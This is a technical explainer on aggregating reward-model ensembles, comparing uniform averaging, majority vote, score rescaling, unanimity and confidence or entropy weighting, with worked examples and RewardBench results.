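# Combining the scores of several reward models: averaging, majority vote, entropy weighting and fitted weights

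## What a reward-model ensemble is and how it is scored

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how much people would like that response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, adjusts the assistant so that its responses score higher. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several drafts. A reward-model ensemble is a set of reward models, called its members, together with a formula that turns their scores into one score or one choice. If the members make different mistakes, the combination may err less often than a single member would. The formulas differ in accuracy and in how many labelled examples they need.

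### Reward models and preference pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs. A person, or sometimes a language model, compares two responses to a prompt and marks the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to copy an existing language model, replace the layers that predict the next word with a linear layer that outputs a single number, and train the result on the pairs.

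The link between scores and preferences is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write m for the margin, the score of the first response minus the score of the second. The Bradley–Terry model then sets

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

A margin of 0 gives a probability of one half, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises the loss log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss is 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower, so a confident mistake adds about sixty times as much loss as an equally confident correct ranking. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the offset and scale of a model's scores are partly arbitrary, which makes it harder to average scores across models.

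### Where the members come from

Training several models separately is the way to build an ensemble that takes the most compute. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. That gave 25 reward models per task and size, from which they drew ensembles of five. The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data of the kind used in training. At the largest size, their accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 newly generated responses, they ranked different responses first more than half the time.

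Starting every member from the same pretrained model takes far less compute, but the members tend to resemble one another. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained network several times, gave each copy a new randomly initialised final layer and a random half of the comparisons, and fine-tuned the whole of each copy. Disagreement among members is a good sign of unreliability if it is highest on the examples the ensemble gets wrong, but its correlation with error never rose above 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared starting point had left the members too similar. A builder can also skip training and combine existing reward models from different sources. One baseline in *CSPF* (2026) does this, normalising each model's scores before averaging them.

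A design that needs even less computation keeps one large network and attaches many small scoring layers, or heads, each of which counts as a member. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, attached 100 heads to a language model with two billion parameters. The heads added 550,000 parameters, about 0.03% of the total, and increased the computation needed to run the model by less than 1%. The heads may all learn the same function, in which case no weighting of them can change anything. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each head's output, so each head has to learn to compensate for a different random component. They don't guarantee that this always works, but they found that the heads stayed varied enough in their experiments. Their method for weighting the heads, HyRe, is one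 of the main rules discussed below.

An ensemble can also consist of "LLM judges", which are general-purpose language models prompted to grade or compare responses. The simplest baseline in *Judging the Judges* (2026) is the mean rating of K judges, each given a written list of criteria. Most ensembles of this kind treat their judges as equally reliable. *Who can we trust?* instead estimates each judge's reliability without human labels and gives the more reliable judges more influence.

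One can also query a single judge repeatedly and count its answers as votes, though those votes share most of their errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, reached an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. This judge was wrong more often than right, so it is a poor test of voting. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes two better judges, both J1-Llama models, among its baselines. It lists each with and without the label "Maj@32", which apparently means a majority vote over 32 samples. The vote added between 0.3 and 2.7 points, depending on the judge and the test set, for 32 times the computation.

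### The rules in one formula

All the rules for combining members fit, near enough, into one expression. Let m₁ to m_K be the margins that the K members assign to a pair of responses. The combined margin is

M = w₁·g(m₁) + w₂·g(m₂) + … + w_K·g(m_K),

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The ensemble picks the first response if M is positive and the second if M is negative. For rules that add up margins, g leaves the margin as it is. For rules that count votes, g keeps only the sign: +1 if the member scores the first response higher, −1 if it scores the second higher. An LLM judge that only picks a winner supplies no margin, so it can enter only as a vote.

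| Rule | What it adds up | Where the weights come from | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform averaging | margins | 1/K for every member | none |
| Majority vote | votes | 1/K for every member | none |
| Entropy or confidence weighting | usually margins | the members' own outputs; lower entropy earns more weight | none |
| Exponential reweighting (HyRe) | margins | proportional to exp(−loss) on labelled pairs | a few |
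| Convex weight optimisation | margins | a search for the weights with the lowest loss on labelled pairs | many |
| Oracle weights | margins | chosen with the test labels in hand | the test answers |

Exponential reweighting needs only a few labelled pairs because it computes each member's loss separately and converts it directly into a weight. Convex optimisation needs many because it searches over all the weights together. This lets it use the way members' errors offset one another, but it can also fit chance patterns in a small sample. Oracle weights can't be used in practice because they require knowing the answers in advance. Researchers report them to show how much perfect weights could have improved the result.

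When the weights are the same for every response, a weighted sum of margins equals the margin between two weighted sums of scores. The ensemble can then score a single response on its own, as RLHF requires. Confidence weighting relaxes this condition by letting a member's weight change from one response to the next. A few other formulas don't fit the weighted sum well. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, also tried the median of the members' scores, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers a response's score when members disagree about it.

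A small invented example illustrates all of these rules. Three members, A, B and C, score five labelled pairs. Each margin is the score of the response people prefer minus the score of the other, so a positive margin means the member agrees with the label.

| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| 2 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +2.0 |
| 3 | +0.4 | +0.6 | −2.5 |
| 4 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +3.0 |
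| 5 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −2.0 |
| Pairs right | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Member C has the worst record and by far the largest margins. Real ensembles can contain members like this, especially when their models score on different scales.

### Accuracy on RewardBench and RewardBench 2

The last row of the table gives each model's accuracy: 80% for A, 60% for B and 40% for C. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, computes accuracy the same way on a much larger set. Each entry holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the entry counts as a win if the chosen response scores higher. Accuracy is the share of wins, and guessing yields 50%. An ensemble is scored the same way, using its combined margin.

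Lambert and colleagues wanted the pairs in RewardBench to have a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug in one of two programs or a false statement in one of two answers. Older test sets recorded only which answer annotators preferred, and because annotators disagree, accuracy on those sets tops out between 60% and 70%. The main part of RewardBench has four sections: Chat (358 prompts), Chat Hard (456, many of them written to fool LLM judges), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431, mostly code). The original overall score also included a group of older test sets at half weight, but Lee and colleagues leave that group out and average the four sections. ArmoRM, the best open model in the 2024 paper, scores 89.0 with the older sets and 90.8 without them, so a gap of a point or two between figures from different papers may not reflect a real difference between models.

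Scores have since risen close to 100%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 95.1 and its own two best models, both with eight billion parameters, at 96.4 and 97.8. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page marks the benchmark as saturated. When the members are right 95% of the time, a perfect aggregation rule can add only five points, and a one-point lead in the Chat section amounts to three or four prompts.

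*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. Five of its six domains cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". In these five, a model must score the one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing yields 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, works differently. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, and the best model in the paper's table reached 84.1.

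Part of that drop comes from the format. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B falls from 95.1 to 76.5. If it ranked the right response above any given wrong one 95.1% of the time, and the three comparisons were independent, it would win all three on 0.951³, or 86%, of prompts. The comparisons share the same right response, so they are not independent, and 86% is probably an underestimate. About half of the fall, or more, therefore has to come from harder material.

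Averaging works the same way in the one-in-four format, because the ensemble can score all four responses and pick the one with the highest average. Under majority vote, each member votes for one of the four responses, so three members can easily choose three different ones, and a tie-break then decides between them.

Ties contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) gives its scoring formula as 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × margin. Accuracy measures whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. Margin measures whether the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is wider than the spread among the correct answers, which penalises a model for strongly favouring one correct answer over another. Margin requires numerical scores, so it can't be calculated for a rule that returns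 only a winner. Ties has only 102 prompts, but the overall score gives the six domains equal weight, so each Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one of the 495 in the on-topic domain.

LLM judges also score lower on the newer benchmark. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge and measured 89.66% accuracy on RewardBench and 68.27% on RewardBench 2, with Ties left out. They then wrote reusable evaluation guidance for each domain from 100 labelled cases. Adding it to the judge's prompt raised the two accuracies to 93.75% and 86.78%. A single judge with better instructions gained 18.5 points on the harder test, which is a useful comparison for the gains from aggregation rules. How well any of these accuracies predict results in training is a separate question.

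## Averaging scores and counting votes

A builder can apply uniform averaging or majority vote as soon as the reward models are trained. How the builder first handles differences in the models' offsets and scales can change the result as much as the choice between the two rules.

### Offset and scale

Bradley–Terry training compares two responses to the same prompt and never two responses to different prompts. Write f(x, y) for a member's score for response y to prompt x. Adding a number C(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves every margin as it was:

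[f(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [f(x, y₂) + C(x)] = f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂).

The training loss therefore doesn't determine C(x). Two reward models can rank the responses to a prompt identically even though one scores them around 5 and the other around −2.

Adding a constant to all of one member's scores for a prompt doesn't change how the average ranks the responses, because it shifts every response's average by the same amount. It can change the ranking by minimum or median. Suppose member 1 scores responses P and Q at 2 and 0, and member 2 scores them at 1 and 2. The minimum is 1 for P and 0 for Q, so P ranks higher. Adding 5 to both of member 1's scores changes none of its preferences, but the minimum becomes 1 for P and 2 for Q, so Q ranks higher. The average is half a point higher for P in both cases. When the members' constants are far apart, the minimum is the score of the member with the lowest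 constant, and the median of three is the score of the member with the middle one.

Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to use both rules, so they added a penalty to the training loss for each preference pair:

η · [f(x, chosen) + f(x, rejected)]²,

where η is a small positive number. Scores of 6 and 5 have the same margin as scores of +0.5 and −0.5, but they cost 121η where the centred scores cost nothing. Training therefore pulls every member's scores towards zero, prompt by prompt. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factually supported, have no free constant and don't need the penalty.

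The penalty does little about scale. In principle, members trained with the Bradley–Terry loss share a unit, because a given margin means the same probability in each. In practice, one member may be overconfident, and another may be an LLM judge that rates from 1 to 10. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) converts each judge's scores by subtracting a centre and dividing by a scale, both estimated from data not used for training or evaluation. It also warns that replacing scores with ranks doesn't make them safe to add. Where equal steps in a judge's score don't mean equal steps in quality, the builder has to learn the conversion against a common target, for example with isotonic calibration, which fits a never-decreasing curve from scores to outcomes.

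*DARC* (2026) rescales scores within each prompt. For each scorer, it subtracts the mean score over all the candidate responses and divides by the standard deviation. This removes both the offset and the scale, but it requires the scores of all the candidates before any can be rescaled. When there are only two candidates with one score each, the rescaled scores are always +0.71 and −0.71, whatever the margin, so averaging them across scorers is the same as taking a majority vote.

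### Averaging margins, rescaled margins or probabilities

For the three members in the example above, the table gives the combined result for each pair under four rules, showing how much these choices matter. Depending on the rule, a pair is right if the average margin is positive, the average probability is above 0.5, or at least two members vote for the preferred response.

| Pair | Average raw margin | Average probability | Average rescaled margin | Votes for and against |
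|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.57 | 0.45 | +0.43 | 2–1 |
| 2 | +0.73 | 0.64 | +0.31 | 2–1 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.44 | +0.34 | 2–1 |
| 4 | +1.13 | 0.68 | +0.57 | 2–1 |
| 5 | −0.60 | 0.39 | −0.08 | 1–2 |
| Pairs right | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Averaging the raw margins reproduces the choice of C, the worst of the three models, on every pair. On pair 1, A and B favour the right response by 0.8 and 0.5, but C's margin of −3.0 outweighs them both.

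To average probabilities, one first passes each margin through the sigmoid. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Hauptvogel and Igel, 2024) defines the general version, which averages the members' predicted probabilities for each option and picks the option with the highest average. The sigmoid limits how much one member can contribute, since it keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Two members that are each 75% sure can cancel a third that is certain of the opposite. In the example, C still outweighs A and B on pair 1, because A and B are 0.19 and 0.12 above one half and C is 0.45 below it.

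The fourth column divides each member's margins by their root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared margin. The root mean square is 0.58 for A, 0.45 for B and 2.54 for C. Calculating it needs no labels, because swapping the two responses in a pair changes only the sign of the margin, and squaring removes the sign. Dividing by the standard deviation would be a mistake because it subtracts the average margin, which depends on which response happens to come first in each pair. After rescaling, C has about the same influence as A and B, and the ensemble gets four pairs right.

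Majority vote also gets four right, so neither rule beats A alone, which gets the same number. On pair 5, only B ranks the responses correctly, and treating the members equally gives no reason to follow B.

An ensemble that rescales the margins can still score a single response, as long as the scales are fixed. Votes and averaged Bradley–Terry probabilities are defined only for comparisons, so they are awkward to use as a reward in RLHF.

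### Why averaging helps and what limits it

Suppose each member's margin equals the true margin plus an error. The errors average zero, have variance s², and have correlation r between any two members. The variance of the average of K members is then

(1/K²) · [K·s² + K(K − 1)·r·s²] = s² · (r + (1 − r)/K).

If each member's error has variance s² and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.2s². With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 0.6s², about the same as averaging 1.7 independent members, and even a hundred members would only reduce it to 0.505s². Adding members can't reduce the variance below r·s², where r is the correlation, so after the first few it is more useful to look for members that make different mistakes.

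*Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* (Tumer and Ghosh, 1999) works out how averaging changes the error rate. It splits a classifier's errors into a part that even the best possible classifier would make, because the categories overlap, and an added part caused by the classifier's own imperfections. In preference data, the unavoidable part includes pairs on which people disagree. Averaging N unbiased members with uncorrelated errors divides the added part by N and does not change the unavoidable part. If the members are also biased, averaging helps only as far as their biases offset each other. If averaging divides the bias by z, and bias and noise matter about equally, the added error falls by a factor equal to the smaller of z² and N. Five members that all overrate long answers by the same amount have z = 1, so averaging does not reduce that mistake. Tumer and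 Ghosh recommend simple averaging for members that do the same task about equally well, but warn that outliers and uneven members can spoil the average, and C is both an outlier and uneven.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the similarity of an ensemble's members matters by comparing two ensembles that each averaged the scores of five reward models. Each ensemble picked the best of several generated summaries, and a larger reward model compared the pick with a summary from the original language model. Picks by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. The ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3%, and the one whose members were pretrained separately won 90%. Separate pretraining more than doubled the gain, from 2.0 points to 4.7, but it didn't remove the mistakes that all five models shared. When Eisenstein and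 colleagues trained a chat assistant against an ensemble of this kind, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the human preference data.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses simulation to measure how much correlated errors weaken a majority vote. Nine judges sorted 1,000 items into three categories. The study tabulates how often each judge gives each answer when a given answer is correct, separately for items that people find easy, middling and hard. The items are split this way because judges that all fail on hard items would look correlated even if they had nothing else in common. The study then simulates judges with the same error rates that vote independently, 10,000 times per item, and compares their majority's accuracy with that of the real panel. The nine judges were worth about two independent ones, which corresponds to an error correlation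 of about 0.44 in the variance formula above.

### Asking one judge several times

Repeated samples from one judge are the extreme case of correlated members. They differ only in the randomness of text generation, so averaging can remove only that randomness. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the effect of this averaging on the 1,753 prompts in RewardBench 2 outside the Ties domain. The judge rated every response from 1 to 10, either once or eight times, and the response with the highest average rating won.

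| Judge | One sample | Average of eight | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 82.7% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 19.1 |

These gains are much larger than the few points that repeated votes added for the judges mentioned earlier. Ties probably explain a good part of the difference. Lail and Markham count a prompt as wrong if the right response shares the top rating with another, and a judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 often produces such ties. For GPT-5.4, 20.4% of prompts ended in a tie with one sample and 4.5% with eight.

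Ties fell by 15.9 points while accuracy rose by 9.8. If the tie rate counts ties for first place, the share of prompts on which a wrong response won outright must have risen from 7.9% to 14.0%. On balance, about six in ten of the ties that disappeared became right answers and four in ten became wrong ones. Choosing at random between two tied responses, one of them right, would be right five times in ten. Averaging eight whole numbers gives the judge a finer scale, and the gain in accuracy would be smaller under a rule that gave partial credit for ties.

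Two other findings fit this reading. The ratings for each response varied little, with an average standard deviation of 0.31 points. At temperature 0, where a model is supposed to give the same answer every time, eight samples still raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% because the outputs varied slightly. Lail and Markham describe the technique as noise control and don't think it improves the judge's judgement.

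Averaging is still a cheap improvement. Three samples give about 70% of the gain. Eight samples from GPT-5.4 cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the input once. Eight samples from GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as one from GPT-5.4 and score 7.5 points higher. The judges ran with reasoning off, and Lail and Markham point out that reasoning might itself reduce the noise and leave less for averaging to remove.

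### Counting votes

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose three members each rank 70% of pairs correctly and err independently. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of pairs, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right on 78.4%. Hauptvogel and Igel prove a limit for larger groups. If M independent voters are each wrong at most a fraction p of the time, and p is below one half, the majority is wrong at most

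exp(−2 · [(M + 1)/2 − M·p]² / M)

of the time. For p = 0.3 this limit is 8.9% with 25 voters and 0.02% with 101. They call independence idealised and unrealistic, and it doesn't take much correlation to undo the gain. If the three members at 70% all give the same answer on half of the pairs and vote independently on the other half, the majority reaches 74.2%, and half of the improvement is gone.

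Majority voting lowers accuracy when members are wrong more often than right. Three independent members that are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right 35.2% of the time. Voting can also do worse than the best member when members differ in accuracy. With independent members at 90%, 60% and 60%, the majority is right if the strong member and at least one weak member are right (0.9 × 0.84 = 75.6%), or if the strong member is wrong and both weak ones are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 3.6%). The total is 79.2%, almost 11 points worse than using the strong member alone. When the other two members are at 60%, equal voting beats the best member only if the best member is below about 69%. Weighting votes by reliability avoids this problem, but estimating reliability usually takes labels.

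A vote also discards the size of each margin. If three members give margins of +2.0, −0.1 and −0.1, the average is +0.6, but the vote goes two to one the other way, even though those two margins are close to zero. Whether this hurts depends on whether a member with a large margin is more likely to be right. To illustrate both cases, suppose every pair has the same true margin, the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, and an ordinary member ranks 70% of pairs correctly. In the right-hand column, the third member's errors are ten times as large, which lowers its accuracy to 52%.

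| Rule | Three equal members | One member with errors ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Average of raw margins | 81.8% | 56.2% |
| Average of rescaled margins | 81.8% | 73.0% |
| Majority vote | 78.4% | 70.9% |

When the members are equal, the vote does 3.4 points worse than averaging because it ignores the size of the margins. When one member's scores vary wildly, raw averaging does much worse than a single good member, while the vote and the rescaled average do slightly better.

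Experimental results are also mixed. *EvoLM* (2026) combined the rewards of five judges with one to four billion parameters each. Averaging the judges' scores led to 37.9% on RewardBench 2, and majority voting led to 42.7%. *EvoLM* attributes the gap to averaging across judges that are calibrated differently. However, most of the gap comes from the small Ties domain, where averaging scored 30.0% and voting 50.3%. Across the other five domains, the mean is 39.5% for averaging and 41.2% for voting, and averaging is ahead on factual accuracy, precise instructions and mathematics. The benchmark scores also appear to come from systems trained with each rule, so they test the rules only indirectly.

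*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that averaging works better than majority voting. It combines ratings from paraphrases of one judging prompt and correlates the result with human scores on three datasets.

| Dataset | Most common rating | Average rating | Most common rating, if more than half agree | The same, with the average where they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
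| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The average beats the most common rating on all three datasets, by 0.07 to 0.11. Paraphrases of one prompt presumably produce ratings on a similar scale, so no member distorts the average, while the vote ignores how far apart the ratings are. *EvoLM* used judges from four model families, and differences in their scales were a problem. The two results are compatible if averaging suits members that share a scale and voting suits members that don't.

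### Ties and more than two responses

With an odd number of members and two responses, a vote always has a winner if every member picks a response. With four responses, as in most of RewardBench 2, the right response can win without a majority because the wrong votes may be split among the other three. Suppose three independent members each pick the right response out of four 40% of the time and spread their wrong votes evenly. At least two of them pick the right response on 35.2% of prompts. On another 28.8%, all three pick different responses, one of which is right. The ensemble's accuracy is 44.8% if a random draw settles these ties, but 35.2%, lower than a single member's, if ties count as wrong. Lail and Markham give ties no credit, while *CSPF* gives half credit when one of its baselines scores responses equally.

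The FLIP experiment shows how badly this can go. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLIP, a method in which a small language model sees only a response and guesses which instruction produced it. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. The paper compares FLIP with three ordinary ways of using the same model as a judge: rating each response, ranking all four at once, and comparing them in pairs. The test used 13 models with at most eight billion parameters and 1,313 prompts from four domains of RewardBench 2, where choosing at random is right 25% of the time.

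| Method | Average accuracy over 13 models |
|---|---|
| Rating each response | 17.3% |
| Ranking all four | 21.0% |
| Comparing in pairs | 19.7% |
| FLIP | 34.5% |
| Majority vote of all four methods | 20.4% |

The vote scored 14 points lower than FLIP alone and slightly lower than ranking, the best of the other three methods. On the domain that tests staying on topic, FLIP scored 59.6% and the vote 32.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary judging methods are so unreliable in small models that a vote adds noise.

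If four members with these accuracies voted independently, spread their wrong votes evenly and lost every tie, the vote would be right on about 16% of prompts, which is similar to the observed result. The weakness is partly due to format, since Wang and colleagues give no credit for ties or for outputs without a readable verdict, and comparing in pairs produced a usable verdict on only 64.5% of prompts. But FLIP also leads when they count only the usable verdicts, with 40.2% against 34.3% for the next best method. The result is strong evidence against giving equal votes to members of very different quality, especially when most of them do worse than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting might work better with larger models, whose ordinary judgements are competitive with FLIP.

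Every rule for combining scores has a further difficulty when there are three or more responses to choose from. *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* (Kedziora, 2024) gives an example with three members and three options. The members' average score is 0.4000 for option 1 and 0.3967 for option 2, so the ensemble picks option 1. Then one member raises its score for option 2 from 0.34 to 0.36, which is still below the 0.40 it gives option 1. The average for option 2 rises to 0.4033, and the ensemble switches to option 2, although every member ranks the options as before.

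Kedziora proves that this sort of thing is unavoidable if there are at least three options and the members can produce any ranking. Every rule that doesn't simply copy one member will sometimes do at least one of the following:

- override a preference that all the members share;
- switch between two options when no member has switched;
- change its choice when someone adds or removes an option that it wouldn't have picked.

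The proof builds on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about elections. Averaging scores has the middle defect, as the example shows. One can see this defect as a trade-off for using the size of the margins, and it may be worth accepting.

When each member votes for its favourite response, the winner can depend on which other candidates are included. Suppose three of seven members prefer response X and four prefer Y, so Y wins. If a near-copy of Y is added and takes two of its votes, X wins with three votes against two and two. Averaging on fixed scales avoids this, because the scores of X and Y don't depend on the other candidates. Rescaling within each prompt, as in *DARC*, brings the dependence back. If one member scores a candidate extremely low, the spread of that member's scores increases, and rescaling then reduces the member's influence on the choice among the other candidates.

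### Requiring more than a simple majority

A stricter vote gives an answer only when enough members agree. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the rule that requires more than half of the paraphrases to agree has the highest correlation with human scores on every dataset. But the rule drops items without a majority, which are probably the harder ones, so its correlation is measured on an easier set. If the dropped items are given their average rating instead, the correlation falls below that of plain averaging on two of the three datasets. The stricter rule is therefore good for filtering items but doubtful as a replacement for averaging.

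A stricter rule than majority vote is unanimity, which *CUARewardBench* (2025) tests on reward models that judge from screenshots whether an AI agent operating a computer completed its task. Human annotators had labelled 272 such runs, 139 of them successes. Two of the ensemble's three members are the vision-language models Qwen2.5VL-32B and GLM-4.5V-106B, both given the same strict prompt. The third is GLM with a more lenient prompt. The ensemble declares success or failure only if all three members agree, and otherwise abstains.

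| | Majority vote | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Runs decided | 272 | 178 |
| Right among those decided | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| "Success" verdicts that are correct | 81.6% | 89.8% |
| "Failure" verdicts that are correct | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| Successful runs recognised as such | 86.3% | 56.8% |

Majority voting adds little here, because the best single member is already right on 82.0% of runs. Requiring unanimity is more reliable, but it leaves a third of the runs undecided, as calculated from the published rates. A builder can therefore use agreement among the members to judge which verdicts to trust. When the members all agree, the majority vote gives the same verdict. On the other 94 runs they split two to one, and the majority was right only 63 times, or 67%.

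*CUARewardBench* also shows how a tie-break can reduce false successes but add false failures. With only two members, Qwen and GLM on the strict prompt, its majority rule counts a split as a failure. Compared with GLM alone, the share of "success" verdicts that are correct rises from 82.9% to 90.1%, but the share of "failure" verdicts that are correct falls from 77.6% to 68.5%, and overall accuracy falls from 80.1% to 75.7%.

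Independent members would gain even more from unanimity. Three members, each 70% accurate, would agree on 37% of pairs and be right on 92.7% of those. Correlated members agree more often, partly because they make the same mistakes. Requiring unanimity also leaves more cases undecided when the task is harder. *CUARewardBench* applied the unanimous rule to single steps within a run, with a different prompt for the third member. The ensemble reached a verdict on only 45% of the 346 labelled steps and was right on 83% of those.

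The benchmark's creators argue that unreliable rewards do more damage in training than missing ones, since a developer can generate more runs to replace abstentions. This works if the abstentions are random. If they occur mostly on the hardest tasks, extra runs will yield more verdicts on easy tasks and few on the tasks where the agent has most to learn. The creators list this as an open question and didn't test the rule in reinforcement learning.

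## Weighting members by entropy or confidence

Equal votes did badly in the FLIP experiment because the members differed so much in quality. A builder without labels can still look for signs of quality in the members' outputs. Two rules do this, and both are called entropy weighting.

Confidence weighting works on one input at a time. A member counts for more on a pair of responses when its own probability for that pair is far from one half. The entropy of a yes-or-no probability p,

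H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p),

peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so a confident member is also a low-entropy member.

Fixed entropy weighting gives each member one permanent weight based on its ratings across a whole dataset. The builder counts how often the member gives each rating and calculates the entropy of that distribution. Members with lower entropy get higher weights.

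Confidence weighting and fixed entropy weighting can have opposite effects on the same member. If a member's scores range widely, its margins tend to be large, so confidence weighting raises its influence. Its scores also have high entropy, so fixed entropy weighting lowers its influence.

### Confidence weighting

The standard formula comes from Daniel Jiménez's *Dynamically Weighted Ensemble Neural Networks for Classification* (1998). Jiménez was locating bones on scans of amputees' limbs, to help design prostheses, and wanted to combine several small neural networks. If member k gives probability p_k, its certainty is

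c_k = p_k if p_k ≥ 0.5, and 1 − p_k otherwise.

Member k's weight is its share of the total certainty, w_k = c_k / (c₁ + … + c_K), and the ensemble outputs w₁·p₁ + … + w_K·p_K. For reward models, p_k is the sigmoid of the member's margin.

Certainty in the formula runs only from 0.5 to 1, so a member that outputs 0.5 still gets at least half the weight of a fully confident member. This doesn't match Jiménez's statement that an output close to 0.5 would contribute very little.

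The measured gains were tiny. With six networks in each ensemble, the rule's accuracy was 0.14 percentage points higher than the plain average's on one dataset (about four of 2,880 images) and 0.10 points higher on another. The two methods tied on the other two datasets. The rule's mean squared error was worse than the plain average's on three of the four datasets.

*Combining MF Networks* (Torres-Sospedra, Hernández-Espinosa and Fernández-Redondo, 2006) tests the formula on six other datasets. The table gives the average gain over a single network, in percentage points.

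| Networks in the ensemble | Plain average | Majority vote | Jiménez's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.20 | 10.91 | 9.85 |
| 9 | 12.15 | 11.60 | 10.34 |
| 20 | 12.23 | 11.70 | 10.07 |
| 40 | 12.38 | 11.95 | 9.88 |

The rule comes last at every size and falls further behind as the ensemble grows. Part of the problem arises only in tasks with many categories. Torres-Sospedra and colleagues apply the certainty formula to each category separately, so a network that gives a category 0.02 gets a weight based on 0.98 for that category, while a network that gives it 0.6 gets a weight based on 0.6. Confident rejections therefore outweigh moderate support. On a dataset with 11 categories, 40 networks reached 84.3% with the rule and 92.2% with the plain average. But the rule also did worse on a two-category dataset of radar signals, with 89.0% against 90.3% for the plain average.

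In the running example, the rule makes the ensemble depend even more on C, the worst member.

| Pair | Average probability | Confidence-weighted probability | C's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 43% |
| Pairs right | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | |

The ensemble still ranks two pairs correctly, and every probability has moved towards C's. A formula that discounts uncertain members more heavily makes this worse. If the weight is 1 minus the entropy in bits, a member with a probability of 0.5 gets no weight. C's share of the weight on pair 1 then rises to 83%, and the ensemble's probability for the right response drops to 0.15.

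Dividing each member's margins by their root mean square first, as in the previous section, brings the result back to four of five pairs correct. The rescaled average gets the same four pairs right without confidence weights, so the improvement comes entirely from the rescaling.

### When confidence deserves weight

Confidence weights help only if, on a given input, the more confident members are also more likely to be right. A member is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the pairs where it is 80% sure. In the example, A is 63% sure on average and right on 80% of pairs. B is 61% sure and right on 60%. C is 92% sure and right on 40%, so weighting by confidence tends to favor the least accurate member.

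Calibrated members don't always need confidence weights. If their errors are also independent and neither response is favored beforehand, Bayes' rule multiplies the members' odds, which is the same as adding their log-odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a member's log-odds are its margin, so the best combination is the unweighted sum of the margins. Larger margins already count for more in this sum, so a confidence weight would count the same information twice.

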